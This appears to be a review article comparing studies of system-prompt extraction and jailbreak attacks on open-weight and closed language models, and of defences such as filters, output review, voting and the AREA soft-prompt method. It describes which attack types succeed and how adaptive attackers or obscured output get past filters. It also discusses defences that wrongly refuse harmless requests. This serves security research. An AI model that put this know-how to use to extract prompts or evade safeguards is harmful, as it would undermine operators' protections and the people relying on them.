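To catch paraphrases of the system prompt, testers measure how similar a reply is to the prompt in meaning. A program turns each of the two texts into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how closely the lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. However, a reply can resemble the prompt without revealing it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and found that both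 models often explained why they were refusing, which raised the similarity score. The researchers therefore also had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how much each reply revealed.

Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for successful extraction. Wallace and colleagues required more than half of the prompt's words, and other researchers require a ROUGE-L recall above 0.8 or a similarity of at least 0.9. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports four measures: exact match, substring match, similarity of meaning and ROUGE-L. In one of its tests of a defended model, exact match was zero while similarity averaged 0.33.

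The choice of measure also affects which prompts look safe. *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey, reports that *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2024) found longer prompts harder to extract. Part of such an effect can arise when only perfect copies count, because a longer prompt has more words to get wrong. If a model copies each word correctly 99% of the time, it reproduces a 12-word prompt perfectly in about 89% of attempts and a 300-word prompt in about 5%. The ROUGE-L recall would be about 0.99 for both, and an attacker would learn nearly all of either prompt.

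Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito sent each model several queries and used the replies to estimate which text was most likely the true prompt. Later researchers reused their prompt collections. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), for example, takes its secret system messages from two of them, with 500 prompts each. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to multi-turn conversations and measured leakage in four subject areas. Their target prompts consisted of task instructions and documents with specialist knowledge.

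### Raccoon: the same prompts with and without a request for secrecy

In *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from the instructions of 197 GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that users create and share. They used each set of instructions as the system prompt for seven models, two of them open-weight. They wrote 42 attack prompts, three for each of 14 categories. One category, which includes personas, covers attempts to place the model in an imagined situation without constraints. They counted an attempt as successful if the ROUGE-L recall was above 0.8.

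The researchers ran every attack first on the plain instructions and then with each of 14 defences added. These defences are passages that tell the model to keep its instructions private. The researchers excluded the words of the defence from the scoring.

| Model | Best attack, undefended | Average, undefended | Best attack, defended | Average, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (2023, open) | 95% | 70% | 90% | 57% |
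| Mixtral 8x7B (2023, open) | 94% | 62% | 92% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (closed) | 95% | 54% | 60% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, three versions (closed) | 84–94% | 32–44% | 26–61% | 9–23% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version (closed) | 99% | 54% | 3% | 1% |

"Best attack" is the success rate of the most effective of the 42 prompts. The average takes the most effective of the three prompts in each of the 14 categories and averages their success rates. Both measures therefore favour the attacker, which is realistic for open-weight models because attackers can practise on their own copy.

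The undefended columns are weak evidence of how well a model can keep a secret, because a model that hasn't been told to keep its prompt secret is only doing what the user asked. That would explain why GPT-4, the most capable model, has the highest extraction rate for a single attack. Wang and colleagues also found that models with better scores for following instructions tended to give up their prompts more often, although this correlation is based on only seven models, three of them versions of GPT-3.5.

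When the system prompt included an instruction to keep it secret, the success rate of the best attack on GPT-4 fell from 99% to 3%, while the rate on the two open-weight models barely changed. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had given its November 2023 models stronger safety training, but they had no access to the training data. The gap between open and closed models also depends on which closed model is tested. The best attack on GPT-3.5 succeeded 26% of the time against the November version and 57% against the next version, so an update can make a closed model easier to attack.

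*Raccoon* also tests chaining, by combining five of the categories into ten pairs and comparing each pair with its two parts. Under the criterion that Bugnot and colleagues used for jailbreaks, a pair passes only if it beats the better of its two techniques. Without defences, pairs passed in 7 of 70 cases (ten pairs on seven models), and in only 1 of the 20 cases on open-weight models. With defences, 2 of the 10 pairs passed on Llama 2 and 4 on Mixtral, but these counts exaggerate the benefit because they come from whichever defence most favoured the pairs. Combining two techniques in one message therefore seems to help about as rarely in extraction as in jailbreaking.

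### SPE-LLM: smaller and newer models without a defence

*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) tests three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two closed models in a framework called SPE-LLM. It uses three attack queries of its own and three collections of system prompts. Two collections contain short prompts, one a multilingual set of 1,250 and the other a set of 254 roles for ChatGPT, and the third contains longer, synthetic prompts. An extraction counts as successful if the extracted text has a semantic similarity of at least 0.9 to the true prompt. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the three queries, with no defence in place.

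| Model | Short multilingual prompts | Short role prompts | Longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (open) | 92–99% | 67–98% | 68–93% |
| Falcon 3 7B (open) | 87–95% | 82–85% | 54–76% |
| Gemma 2 9B (open) | 76–88% | 68–83% | 79–89% |
| GPT-4 (closed) | 86–99% | 97–99% | 46–87% |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 45–68% | 29–41% | 63–80% |

As in *Raccoon*, undefended models revealed their system prompts most of the time, and GPT-4 was no better than the open-weight models. GPT-4.1 revealed less on the short prompts, even without instructions to keep them private, but was about as vulnerable as the others on the longer prompts.

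The longer collection contains 283,000 prompts, but most of the rates for it are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of about 200. The margin of error would then be up to seven points either way, so small differences within the last column mean little.

Longer prompts were not consistently harder to extract. Llama and Falcon leaked them less often than the short multilingual prompts, but GPT-4.1 leaked them more often than most of the short ones. Das and colleagues report that the open-weight models produced exact copies of short prompts more often than of long ones, but the extracted long prompts still scored high on ROUGE-L and semantic similarity. A few copying errors per hundred words would produce this pattern.

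Even for short prompts, the measured success rate depends on how strict the criterion is. With Llama 3, one of the three queries succeeded on 98% of the role prompts when judged by similarity and 87% when judged by exact match. For Falcon 3, the figures were 85% and 72%. These differences are as large as some of the gaps between models.

### OpenAI's own test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b for system prompt extraction before releasing them in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares them with one closed model, o4-mini. OpenAI had trained both open-weight models to give the system message the highest priority, followed by the application developer's message and then the user's. The figures below are the share of tests in which the model protected the text.

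| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system prompt | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Password in the system message | 96.5% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| Password in the developer's message | 100% | 94.6% | 94.7% |

The open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b revealed their system prompts in 16.8% and 11.9% of the tests. These rates are about 24 and 17 times that of o4-mini, which revealed its prompt in 0.7%.

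On jailbreaks, by contrast, both open-weight models were within about two percentage points of o4-mini. A model can evidently match another at refusing harmful requests and still be much worse at protecting its instructions. OpenAI concludes that a developer who writes safety rules into the system message may get less protection from them with gpt-oss than OpenAI gets with o4-mini. It has no explanation for the gap, and notes that developers can train the open-weight models further.

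For passwords the gap is smaller, and gpt-oss-120b did better than o4-mini when the password was in the developer's message. This may be because a model recognises a password as a secret more readily than it does an ordinary set of instructions. The attack prompts may also differ in strength between the tests, so the rows do not show how much safer passwords are.

### A planted code in 363 models

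In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested far more models, including many from 2026, but defined extraction much more narrowly. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An attack succeeded only if the exact code appeared in a reply. No model could guess the code, so an invented prompt could not count as a successful extraction. However, this method misses partial leaks and counts a model as secure even if it prints every instruction except the code.

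The targets were the 363 text models listed on 6 October 2026 by OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models through one interface. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash carried out the attacks while a researcher supervised and sometimes steered it. The agent obtained the code from 296 models and failed with 50. The other 17 could not be tested, for example because they only produced audio. Of the models that could answer, 86% therefore leaked the code, slightly more than the eight in ten in the paper's title.

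Serpa and colleagues list the outcome for each model but do not compare open-weight and closed models as groups. Among the open-weight models of 2026, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen 3.8 27B, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all revealed the full code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was also the model behind the attacker, revealed it too. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro did not, although MiMo leaked part of the code. Partial leaks did not count in the scoring.

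About half of the 50 models that did not reveal the code are OpenAI's, including GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's newest models did not reveal it either, but slightly older closed models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, did. As in *Raccoon*'s results with a request for secrecy, the most resistant models were recent closed ones, but not all closed models resisted.

These results are not attack success rates in the usual sense, because one success in any number of attempts was enough. In OpenAI's own test, gpt-oss-120b protected a password in the system message 96.5% of the time, yet it revealed the code to Serpa and colleagues' agent. The two results are compatible, because if each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 3.5%, an attacker has about an even chance of at least one success within 20 attempts.

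The number of attempts also differed between models, because the agent dropped each model once it had leaked its system prompt and tried later methods only on the rest. Most of the leaks took a single message. In the final stage, about 2,700 conversations with the remaining models produced just one more leak, which suggests that their resistance was not simply due to too few attempts. A persona attack also failed at this stage, but the agent was trying it on the hardest targets, so this is not evidence that persona attacks work badly in general.

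The code had no meaning, and Serpa and colleagues caution that a model might guard a bank card number or a customer's records more carefully. OpenAI's results for passwords make this plausible. A model might also guard real secrets less carefully, since a real system prompt is long and may mention a secret only in passing, without an instruction to protect it.

### An audit of 1,200 deployed applications

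Benchmarks leave out much of what surrounds a deployed model, such as filters, tools and the developer's actual instructions. Yang and colleagues attacked real applications on six commercial platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose 200 applications from each platform that varied in category, function and popularity. They took their attack queries from public security communities and sent each one ten times.

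They found leaks in 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (88.7%). Rates across the anonymised platforms ranged from 81.0% to 93.5%. These are shares of applications rather than of attempts, so they should be higher than per-attempt success rates.

According to Serpa and colleagues, a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs were vulnerable to system prompt extraction.

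#### Confirming a leak without the true prompt

When Yang and colleagues could reach an application's developer, they asked whether the extracted text was the real system prompt. Otherwise, they accepted a suspected leak only if the same content appeared in at least 7 of the 10 replies to a query and two researchers then independently confirmed it from the logs.

Consistency is weaker evidence than a developer's confirmation. A model deployed as a travel planner can invent plausible instructions for that role, and if its settings allow little randomness, it will produce much the same ones each time. Because the rule required the same content but not the same wording, some invented prompts could have passed. The two researchers would have had trouble spotting them because they didn't know the true prompt.

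A model might invent the same generic rule about politeness ten times in a row, but not the same working access key or developer's home address. Repeated extractions that match are therefore nearly as good as confirmation when the leak contains such details, but they prove little when the prompt is short and generic. The evidence behind the total of 1,064 is strongest for the applications whose developers confirmed the leak or whose prompts contained something nobody could guess.

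The rule can also miss real leaks. If a query extracts the prompt half the time, the chance that at least 7 of 10 replies contain it is only about 17%. The researchers tried many queries, and one that met the threshold was presumably enough, so they would have caught most applications that leak easily. But an application that leaks its prompt only occasionally could have counted as secure, even though an attacker needs only one reply that contains the prompt.

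*Just Ask* (2026) reports successful extraction from all 41 models it covers and likewise scores most of the results by how well repeated extractions agree.

#### What the audit can say about open-weight models

Yang and colleagues report their results by platform, not by the model behind each application, so the 88.7% describes applications and can't be used as a success rate for open-weight models. The 12.5-point spread between platforms could come from the models, the filters, how developers on each platform write prompts, or chance differences between the samples.

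Every platform had a leak rate of at least 81%, so at least 162 of the 200 GPT Store applications, which run on OpenAI's models, leaked their system prompts. By contrast, OpenAI reports that o4-mini protected its system prompt in 99.3% of tests. The results may differ because the GPT Store used other OpenAI models, or because the auditors could try many queries ten times each. Many of the prompts also didn't ask for secrecy, and *Raccoon* showed how much that mattered for GPT-4.

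About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had instructions in their prompts not to reveal the prompt. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that such instructions offer little protection. The figure alone doesn't show that, because nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that did not leak also had such instructions. But if the leaks are real, it does give a minimum leak rate for applications with these instructions. If all 136 had them, the rate would be 553 ÷ 689, or about 80%. If fewer did, it would be higher.

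To look for a reason, Yang and colleagues turned to three open-weight models whose internals they could inspect: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They combined 10 system prompts, 200 attacks and 100 secrecy instructions, which makes 200,000 tests per model. In each test they measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. They calculated

share of attention = attention to the secrecy instruction ÷ (attention to the secrecy instruction + attention to the attack)

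where both terms are averages per token. In successful attacks this share tended to be lower than in failed ones, already at the first token of the reply. The researchers call this attention drift and built a defence on it. The measurement doesn't settle what causes what. A model that is about to carry out a request has to attend to that request, so low attention to the secrecy instruction could be a consequence of the decision to comply.

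### Whether a leaked system prompt matters

One response to these figures is that the system prompt was never a safe place for a secret. OWASP, which publishes widely used guidance on software security, lists system prompt leakage among the main risks of applications built on language models. But its guidance, quoted by Serpa and colleagues, also says that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret". It advises developers to keep passwords and access keys out of the prompt and not to rely on it to enforce security. On this view, if the school pastes the answers to next week's test into the homework helper's prompt, the school is at fault for putting them within the model's reach, and a pupil who extracts them only reveals that mistake.

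The contents of the leaked prompts in the audit partly support this view. They also show that developers don't always follow the guidance.

| Content of the leaked prompts | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions and working rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Details of workflows and tools | 5.1% | 54 |
| Material from private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal details | 2.9% | 31 |
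| Access keys and similar secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
| The platform's internal safety rules | 0.8% | 9 |

The table shows that access keys were rare, although Yang and colleagues write in their summary that leaks often expose sensitive information such as these keys. A leaked key can still do serious damage to the application concerned. One popular travel planner had its key for a map service in the prompt, and anyone who extracted it could have used the service at the developer's expense. OWASP's advice would have prevented this harm completely, because the developer could have kept the key in ordinary software that calls the map service for the model. There is no reason to put personal details such as home addresses in a prompt.

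The advice does not help with the first row. A model needs its task instructions to follow them, so the developer can't move them elsewhere. For some applications, these instructions are most of the product, and a competitor who obtains them can build a copy in minutes. Yang and colleagues treat the system prompt as intellectual property for this reason. They acknowledge that their similarity scores don't measure how useful a leaked prompt is to an attacker, and suggest that future tests check whether extracted prompts help someone clone an application.

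Secrecy may not protect that value. Xia and colleagues distinguish stealing a prompt's wording from stealing its function. To steal the function, an attacker studies how an application responds to various inputs and writes a substitute prompt that gets similar results, without ever seeing the original. People can also often read well-known prompts without attacking anything. Serpa and colleagues note that public collections on GitHub contain the system prompts of more than 30 AI products, including the coding tools Cursor and Devin.

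More seriously, a leaked prompt can help with the next attack. Yang and colleagues cite a reported weakness in Windsurf, a coding assistant, where an attacker could use details from the prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and read private configuration files. They mention a similar case in an email assistant. On one of the six platforms, the leaked text included the rules the platform's model used to recognise attacks, so an attacker could learn what to avoid. In the Windsurf case, though, the poorly protected tool was the more basic fault. Securing it would have prevented the attack even if the prompt were public. Hiding the prompt would not have been enough, because an attacker could still have guessed how the tool worked.

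The companies behind all six platforms acknowledged the reports from Yang and colleagues, but they did not agree on how serious the leaks were. Alibaba and Baidu classed them as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while the other four assigned no severity level.

The evidence favours OWASP's position as a design rule for operators, because an application that is safe with a public prompt doesn't depend on any of the rates above. The position is weaker as a reason to ignore extraction, since some developers will keep putting keys and personal details into prompts, and a model that resists extraction limits the damage when they do. Operators who choose an open-weight model have more reason to follow the rule strictly, because most of the open-weight models in these tests revealed their prompts or secrets that testers had planted, even after explicit instructions to keep them secret.

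## Trials of defences

Keeping secrets out of the system prompt limits the damage from extraction, but it doesn't stop a persona or a gradual conversation from drawing out harmful content. Operators can add defences against both. *SoK: Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) divides defences into detection, which flags a suspicious prompt or reply, and mitigation, which changes the prompt, the model or the reply. Changing the model, as circuit breakers do, takes further training that many small operators can't afford, so researchers have also tested defences that don't change the weights.

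### Five defences and what they cost

Jaiswal and colleagues tested five defences of this kind on small open-weight models.

An input filter scores the user's message for known attack phrases and suspicious patterns before the model receives it, then blocks or edits any message above a threshold. This adds almost no delay, but a paraphrased attack can get past the filter, and someone has to keep the patterns up to date. The filter may also block a harmless question, such as a pupil asking what a jailbreak is.

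Comparing messages with known attacks catches more paraphrases. The operator stores embeddings of documented attacks and flags any message whose embedding is close to one of them. The search adds a moderate delay, and an attack unlike any in the collection gets through. Loosening the similarity threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages.

A hardened system prompt adds safety rules, a statement that users can't override them, and set wording for refusals. It requires little except space in the context. However, it only works if the model prioritizes these rules over the user's message, which the open-weight models in Geng and colleagues' tests usually failed to do.

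In voting, the model writes several answers to the same message, usually three to five, and the system labels each one safe or harmful and follows the majority. This multiplies the computation by the number of answers. If each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that most of three answers are harmful is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If the probability p that a single answer complies is 0.2, voting halves the rate to about 10%. At p = 0.6, voting raises it slightly, to about 65%. Voting therefore helps with a model that complies occasionally, but not with one that usually does.

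In output review, a second model reads the request and the reply and decides whether the user may see the reply. Because the reviewer judges the content of the reply, disguising the request helps the attacker only if the disguise also misleads the reviewer. The extra step can double the waiting time. An attack may also work on the reviewer, particularly if it is the same model that wrote the reply.

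### 2,220 tests without an undefended control

For the defended phase of their study, Jaiswal and colleagues chose 74 longer and more elaborate prompts, many of which combined role-play, instruction override and reasoning in several steps. They ran every prompt on six models with each of the five defences, which makes 74 × 6 × 5 = 2,220 tests. They don't give every rate in figures, but they report these:

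| Defence | Share of prompts that drew harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Output review | 0% on Qwen3 4B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, about 9.5% on Llama 3.2 1B |
| Hardened system prompt | Near 0% on Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, about 39% on Llama 3.2 3B |
| Voting | About 13–15% on Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B |
| Comparison with known attacks | About 25–30% on the larger models |
| Input filter | Over 30% on Gemma 3 1B, about 42% on Llama 3.2 3B |

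Output review did best on every model, and input filtering did worst overall. This ranking is the most reliable result of the phase because all five defences were tested on the same prompts. Small differences mean little, though. On Llama 3.2 3B, the 42% for input filtering and the 39% for the hardened system prompt differ by only about two prompts out of 74 (31 and 29).

The zero for Qwen3 4B also calls for caution, because the model completed no replies in the undefended jailbreak test and Jaiswal and colleagues don't say how many it completed here.

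The paper concludes that "intrinsic" refusal protects better than external filtering. But it classes output review as intrinsic, even though a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the replies, so both checks are external to the model that answers. The results favour a check that can interpret the reply over one that matches patterns in the request.

The tests also can't show how much any defence reduced the number of harmful replies, because the researchers never ran the 74 prompts without a defence. They still describe a substantial reduction, and state that no model gave harmful replies at a higher rate with a defence than without one. The second claim is false for DeepSeek-R1 1.5B if the undefended jailbreak set is the baseline, since the model gave one harmful reply to 73 prompts there and 13–15% with voting. Voting is unlikely to have made the model ten times more vulnerable, so the new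 prompts were probably harder to resist. If so, the defences may have achieved more than a comparison of the two phases suggests. Running the new prompts on the six models without a defence would have needed only 444 more tests.

### Famous prompts and attackers who adapt

Chu and colleagues measured how much eight defences reduced the success of their jailbreak attacks, testing each defence alone and then all of them together. The defences included a safety reminder added to the prompt, a check for improbable text, and several classifiers, four of them from Meta. The Meta classifiers included Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, and Prompt Guard, a much smaller model trained to recognise attacks. The table gives success rates averaged over the models on which each attack ran.

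| Attack | No defence | Reminder | Llama Guard 3 | Prompt Guard | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, the hand-written persona | 62% | 54% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Developer mode (two hand-written prompts) | 43%, 43% | 38%, 39% | 6%, 15% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Automated variations on hand-written prompts (three attacks) | 58–87% | 50–79% | 10–36% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Prompts revised using feedback (four attacks) | 45–65% | 38–59% | 17–38% | 12–59% | 2–19% |

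Prompt Guard alone stopped all the hand-written prompts and nearly all the automated attacks that start from such prompts. Chu and colleagues explain that these prompts resemble one another and differ from what ordinary users write, so a classifier can recognise them easily. They conclude that a high success rate without defences is little evidence that an attack is practical.

Prompt Guard, like the Llama 3 models, may have been trained on these three old prompts, so its zeros don't show that it would detect a newly written character. The reminder, which uses the fewest resources of these defences, lowered AIM's success rate by only eight percentage points.

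Attackers who adapt their prompts can get past many defences that stop a fixed prompt. Three of the four feedback-based attacks still succeeded 16% to 19% of the time with all eight defences running, and an attack that disguises the wording of the request succeeded 36% of the time. Some of these rates probably understate the danger. Many rates are exactly the same with and without a given filter, which suggests that the researchers applied the filters to prompts already developed against undefended models. An attacker who could also revise prompts against the filters might do better.

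"Easy to block" thus describes attacks by someone who copies a well-known prompt from a website, as a pupil attacking the homework helper might, but not attacks by someone who has time to revise his prompts. Open weights help the more persistent attacker here too, because Meta publishes the weights of Llama Guard and Prompt Guard. If an operator uses these filters unchanged, the attacker can download the entire defence along with the model and test his prompts against both.

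### Defences against extraction

A classifier trained on other attacks may miss extraction attempts. Yang and colleagues tested DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, on their extraction queries, and it caught only 38.3% of them. They point out that the detector looks for attempts to hijack the model's task, which extraction queries often don't involve.

#### Three defences in SPE-LLM

Das and colleagues tested three defences designed to protect system prompts. Instruction defence adds an order to keep the prompt secret. Sandwich defence puts such orders before and after the prompt. Prompt filtering checks the finished reply and replaces it with a refusal if it contains the whole system prompt or a long enough run of its words. The table shows the lowest and highest extraction rates across their three attack queries and three collections of prompts.

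| Model | No defence | Instruction | Sandwich | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67–99% | 0–17% | 0–5% | 0–32% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 54–95% | 1–79% | 0–6% | 1–7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68–89% | 65–75% | 19–68% | 0–21% |
| GPT-4 | 46–99% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29–80% | 0% | 0% | 0–2% |

These tests used the same queries with and without the defences, so the differences measure how much the defences reduced the attacks' success. Instructions alone protected both closed models almost completely, as secrecy requests had protected GPT-4 in *Raccoon*. Among the open-weight models, the benefit ranged from large on Llama to small on Gemma, so an operator can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

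For each model and collection, all three attack queries have the same success rate under instruction defence, to two decimal places. This is unexplained, and three different queries are unlikely to match every time unless the rate is zero. Das and colleagues may have run only one query with this defence and repeated the figure, in which case the column is weaker evidence about the other two.

Filtering was the most consistent defence on the open-weight models, but it was weaker on very short prompts. One query still extracted 32% of the short role prompts from Llama. A short prompt has few long runs of words for the filter to match, so a reply that changes a few words can pass the filter and still count as a successful extraction.

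The low attack success rates under filtering are also partly due to the scoring. The filter blocks close copies of the prompt, and the test counts only close copies as successes, so a reply that conveys the rules in a disguised form could pass the filter without being counted. Hong and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past several layers of protection by having the model obscure its output.

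Das and colleagues didn't measure how filtering affects ordinary use. It could interfere with legitimate answers wherever the system prompt contains text that users are supposed to see. If the school puts its homework timetable in the prompt, a helper that correctly quotes it to a pupil may trigger the filter.

#### Measuring leakage and usefulness together

Yang and colleagues tested both sides of this trade-off. Their benchmark, LeakBench, has 50 system prompts, 200 attack queries for each of three open-weight models, and about 5,000 harmless queries that suit the applications' tasks. A language model scored how much each reply to an attack revealed and the quality of replies to harmless queries. The ranges below cover Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, except those for PromptObfuscation, which could not run on Mistral.

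| Defence | Leakage (1–10, lower is better) | Quality of ordinary replies (1–10, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain secrecy instruction | 4.73–6.14 | 6.64–7.64 |
| Four earlier ways of rewording the prompt | 5.25–7.09 | 6.00–7.63 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.53–5.85 | 3.99–5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12–1.14 | 4.34–5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.08–1.95 | 3.98–4.36 |
| AREA, their own defence | 1.40–2.06 | 6.27–7.13 |

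Defences that only change wording kept ordinary replies good but leaked heavily. PromptKeeper reviews replies for statistical signs of a leak. It assumes normal replies are about equally probable, but the probabilities of replies to open-ended questions vary widely, so it flagged too many harmless replies. PromptObfuscation and SysVec leaked very little because they replace the readable system prompt with learned numbers. These numbers did not fully reproduce the original instructions, and the applications worked less well.

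AREA keeps the system prompt and its secrecy instruction, and adds a soft prompt after them. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors that takes the place of words in the model's input but doesn't correspond to any text. The operator trains these vectors, leaving the model's weights unchanged, to minimise

λ₁ × attention loss + λ₂ × refusal loss + λ₃ × usability loss

The attention loss falls as the first word of the reply draws more on the secrecy instruction and less on the user's message. Lowering it counters the attention drift that Yang and colleagues observed in successful attacks. The refusal loss falls as the model becomes more likely to answer extraction attempts with a fixed refusal. The usability loss measures how much replies to harmless questions differ from those of the undefended application. The three weights λ balance these aims.

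Compared with a plain secrecy instruction, AREA cut the leakage score by more than three points on every model but lowered the quality of ordinary replies by 0.4 to 0.8 points. An operator has to repeat the training for each system prompt, which took about nine minutes on one high-end graphics processor, against 12 to 39 minutes for the two defences that replace the prompt. The training also needs access to the model's internals, so a business can do it on an open-weight model it runs but not on a closed model it rents.

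Yang and colleagues designed both AREA and the benchmark, so an independent comparison might be less favourable. But they also attacked AREA with queries written to exploit its design, and the leakage score stayed between 1.00 and 1.34. An automated attacker that revised its queries using only the model's replies made slow, uneven progress.

AREA did much worse when the researchers selected the attacker's best attempts by comparing them with the true system prompt. After 90 rounds, the similarity in meaning between the output and the prompt rose to about 0.67, though most leaks were paraphrases or summaries. A real attacker doesn't have the true prompt, so this test gives a pessimistic limit for that attack. Changing the weight of the usability loss restored some of the protection. Yang and colleagues describe AREA as a mitigation that a sufficiently adaptive attacker may still weaken.

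### Harmless requests wrongly refused

A defence that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Jaiswal, Chu, Das and their colleagues do not report how often their defences wrongly refused requests, so their best defences could owe part of their success to excessive caution. Yang and colleagues' quality scores would reflect wrong refusals, but also other faults.

When most users are honest, even a filter that rarely blocks harmless messages can block more of them than attacks. If the homework helper receives 10,000 messages, of which 10 are attacks, a filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages will stop 9 attacks and about 100 harmless messages. More than nine in ten of the messages it blocks are then harmless. Combining defences can increase these errors. If eight filters each independently block 1% of harmless messages, together they block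 7.7% of them.

Persona attacks are hard to block without also blocking legitimate role-play. A history teacher may want the model to play Napoleon, and a filter that rejects every request to adopt a character would block that too. Output review could allow the role and block only harmful answers, provided the reviewer can distinguish them from harmless answers given in character.

Hong and colleagues cite a study by Bianchi and colleagues, which found that a small number of safety examples in training made models much more resistant to jailbreaks, but too many made them refuse safe requests. Hong and colleagues also cite evidence that safety prompts shift a model's internal representation of a query towards refusal. This shift may affect harmless questions as well as attacks.

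Researchers need harmless prompts as well as attacks to measure how often a defence misses an attack and how often it blocks a harmless prompt. Hong and colleagues published a collection with 445,752 jailbreak prompts and 1,094,122 harmless ones. The harmless prompts that most resemble attacks make the best test, because even a crude filter will let through an obviously harmless prompt, such as a question about algebra.

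### Defences that don't come with the weights

An open-weight model comes without the filters and output review that a company can apply to every user of a closed model. Each operator has to choose and run its own defences and pay for the extra computation, or can leave them all out. The weights include safety training, but Hong and colleagues describe research in which further training removed it from Llama 3 quickly and cheaply.

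With an open-weight model, a deployer's defences can keep the system prompt from an attacker, but not the content the model can produce. If a school's filters stop someone from getting dangerous instructions out of its homework helper, he can download the same model and question it without filters, though the school has still protected its pupils and its reputation. The downloaded copy doesn't contain the school's system prompt, so a defence that stops him from extracting it through the helper keeps it from him.

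## Why studies of the same attack report different rates

Published success rates for the same attack can differ by more than 80 percentage points. Role-play succeeded 1.7% to 8.3% of the time in Bugnot and colleagues' test, depending on the model, and 89.6% of the time in Pathade's. Studies can also disagree about how resistant a model is. In conversation, Gemma 3 1B was the most resistant of Chang and colleagues' eight models, with an attack success rate of 25.86%. It was among the least resistant of Jaiswal and colleagues' models, with rates of 62.8% on the injection set and 67% on the jailbreak set. The studies differ in their prompts, requests, judges and ways of counting, and the published figures allow a rough test of how much each difference matters.

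### Role-play at 8% and at 90%

The two studies define role-play differently. Pathade's class includes hypothetical scenarios as well as fictional characters. Bugnot and colleagues treat stories as a separate technique, fictional framing, which succeeded 46.6% to 69.9% of the time. Pooling equal numbers of their role-play and fictional prompts would give a success rate of 24% to 36%, depending on the model. Counting a request as a success if either technique worked on it would give at most the sum of the two rates, which is 48% on GPT-4 Turbo, 71% on DeepSeek and 73% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The difference in definition therefore explains a large part of the gap, but not all of it.

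The choice of models probably explains little. Both studies tested a version of GPT-4, and Pathade reports a rate of 87.2% for it across all attack types, while Bugnot and colleagues' twelve techniques averaged 7.0%. The system prompts should have narrowed the gap, because Pathade gave each model its recommended safety guidelines, whereas Bugnot and colleagues used the default settings.

The attack prompts matter more. Pathade collected them from places where people mostly share what has worked, while Bugnot and colleagues had a language model rewrite each request without selecting the best results. The choice of character also matters. Lu and colleagues' persona attacks reached 88.5% on one open-weight model, so a rate near 90% is plausible for well-chosen characters.

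Differences in the requests may also contribute. Bugnot and colleagues used openly harmful requests, while Pathade's prompts also cover political and legal topics, where test questions aren't always ones a model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political questions in Chu and colleagues' test with OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering was clearly prohibited for one, borderline for seven and clearly allowed for two. The test's questions about adult content included one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. The inclusion of such questions helps explain why Chu and colleagues' test had a 42% success rate without any attack. Pathade gives no such baseline, so readers can't subtract this effect from the reported rates.

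Repeated attempts alone could, in theory, explain the gap. With an 8.3% chance per try, an attacker needs about 26 independent tries to reach 89.6%, and with a 1.7% chance about 130. Pathade's average of 17 to 22 minutes per successful jailbreak is enough time for many tries, but it doesn't show how many were made.

If the true success rate in Pathade's test was 8.3%, the judge would have had to count about 89% of the failed attempts as successes to produce the reported 89.6%. An error rate that high is possible with a simple judge but not with a careful one.

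### Gemma 3 1B, strong and weak

Gemma 3 1B is the only model that both Chang and colleagues and Jaiswal and colleagues tested. The two studies report conflicting rates for it. Its different ranks needn't conflict, because Chang and colleagues compared it with much larger models and Jaiswal and colleagues compared it with other small ones.

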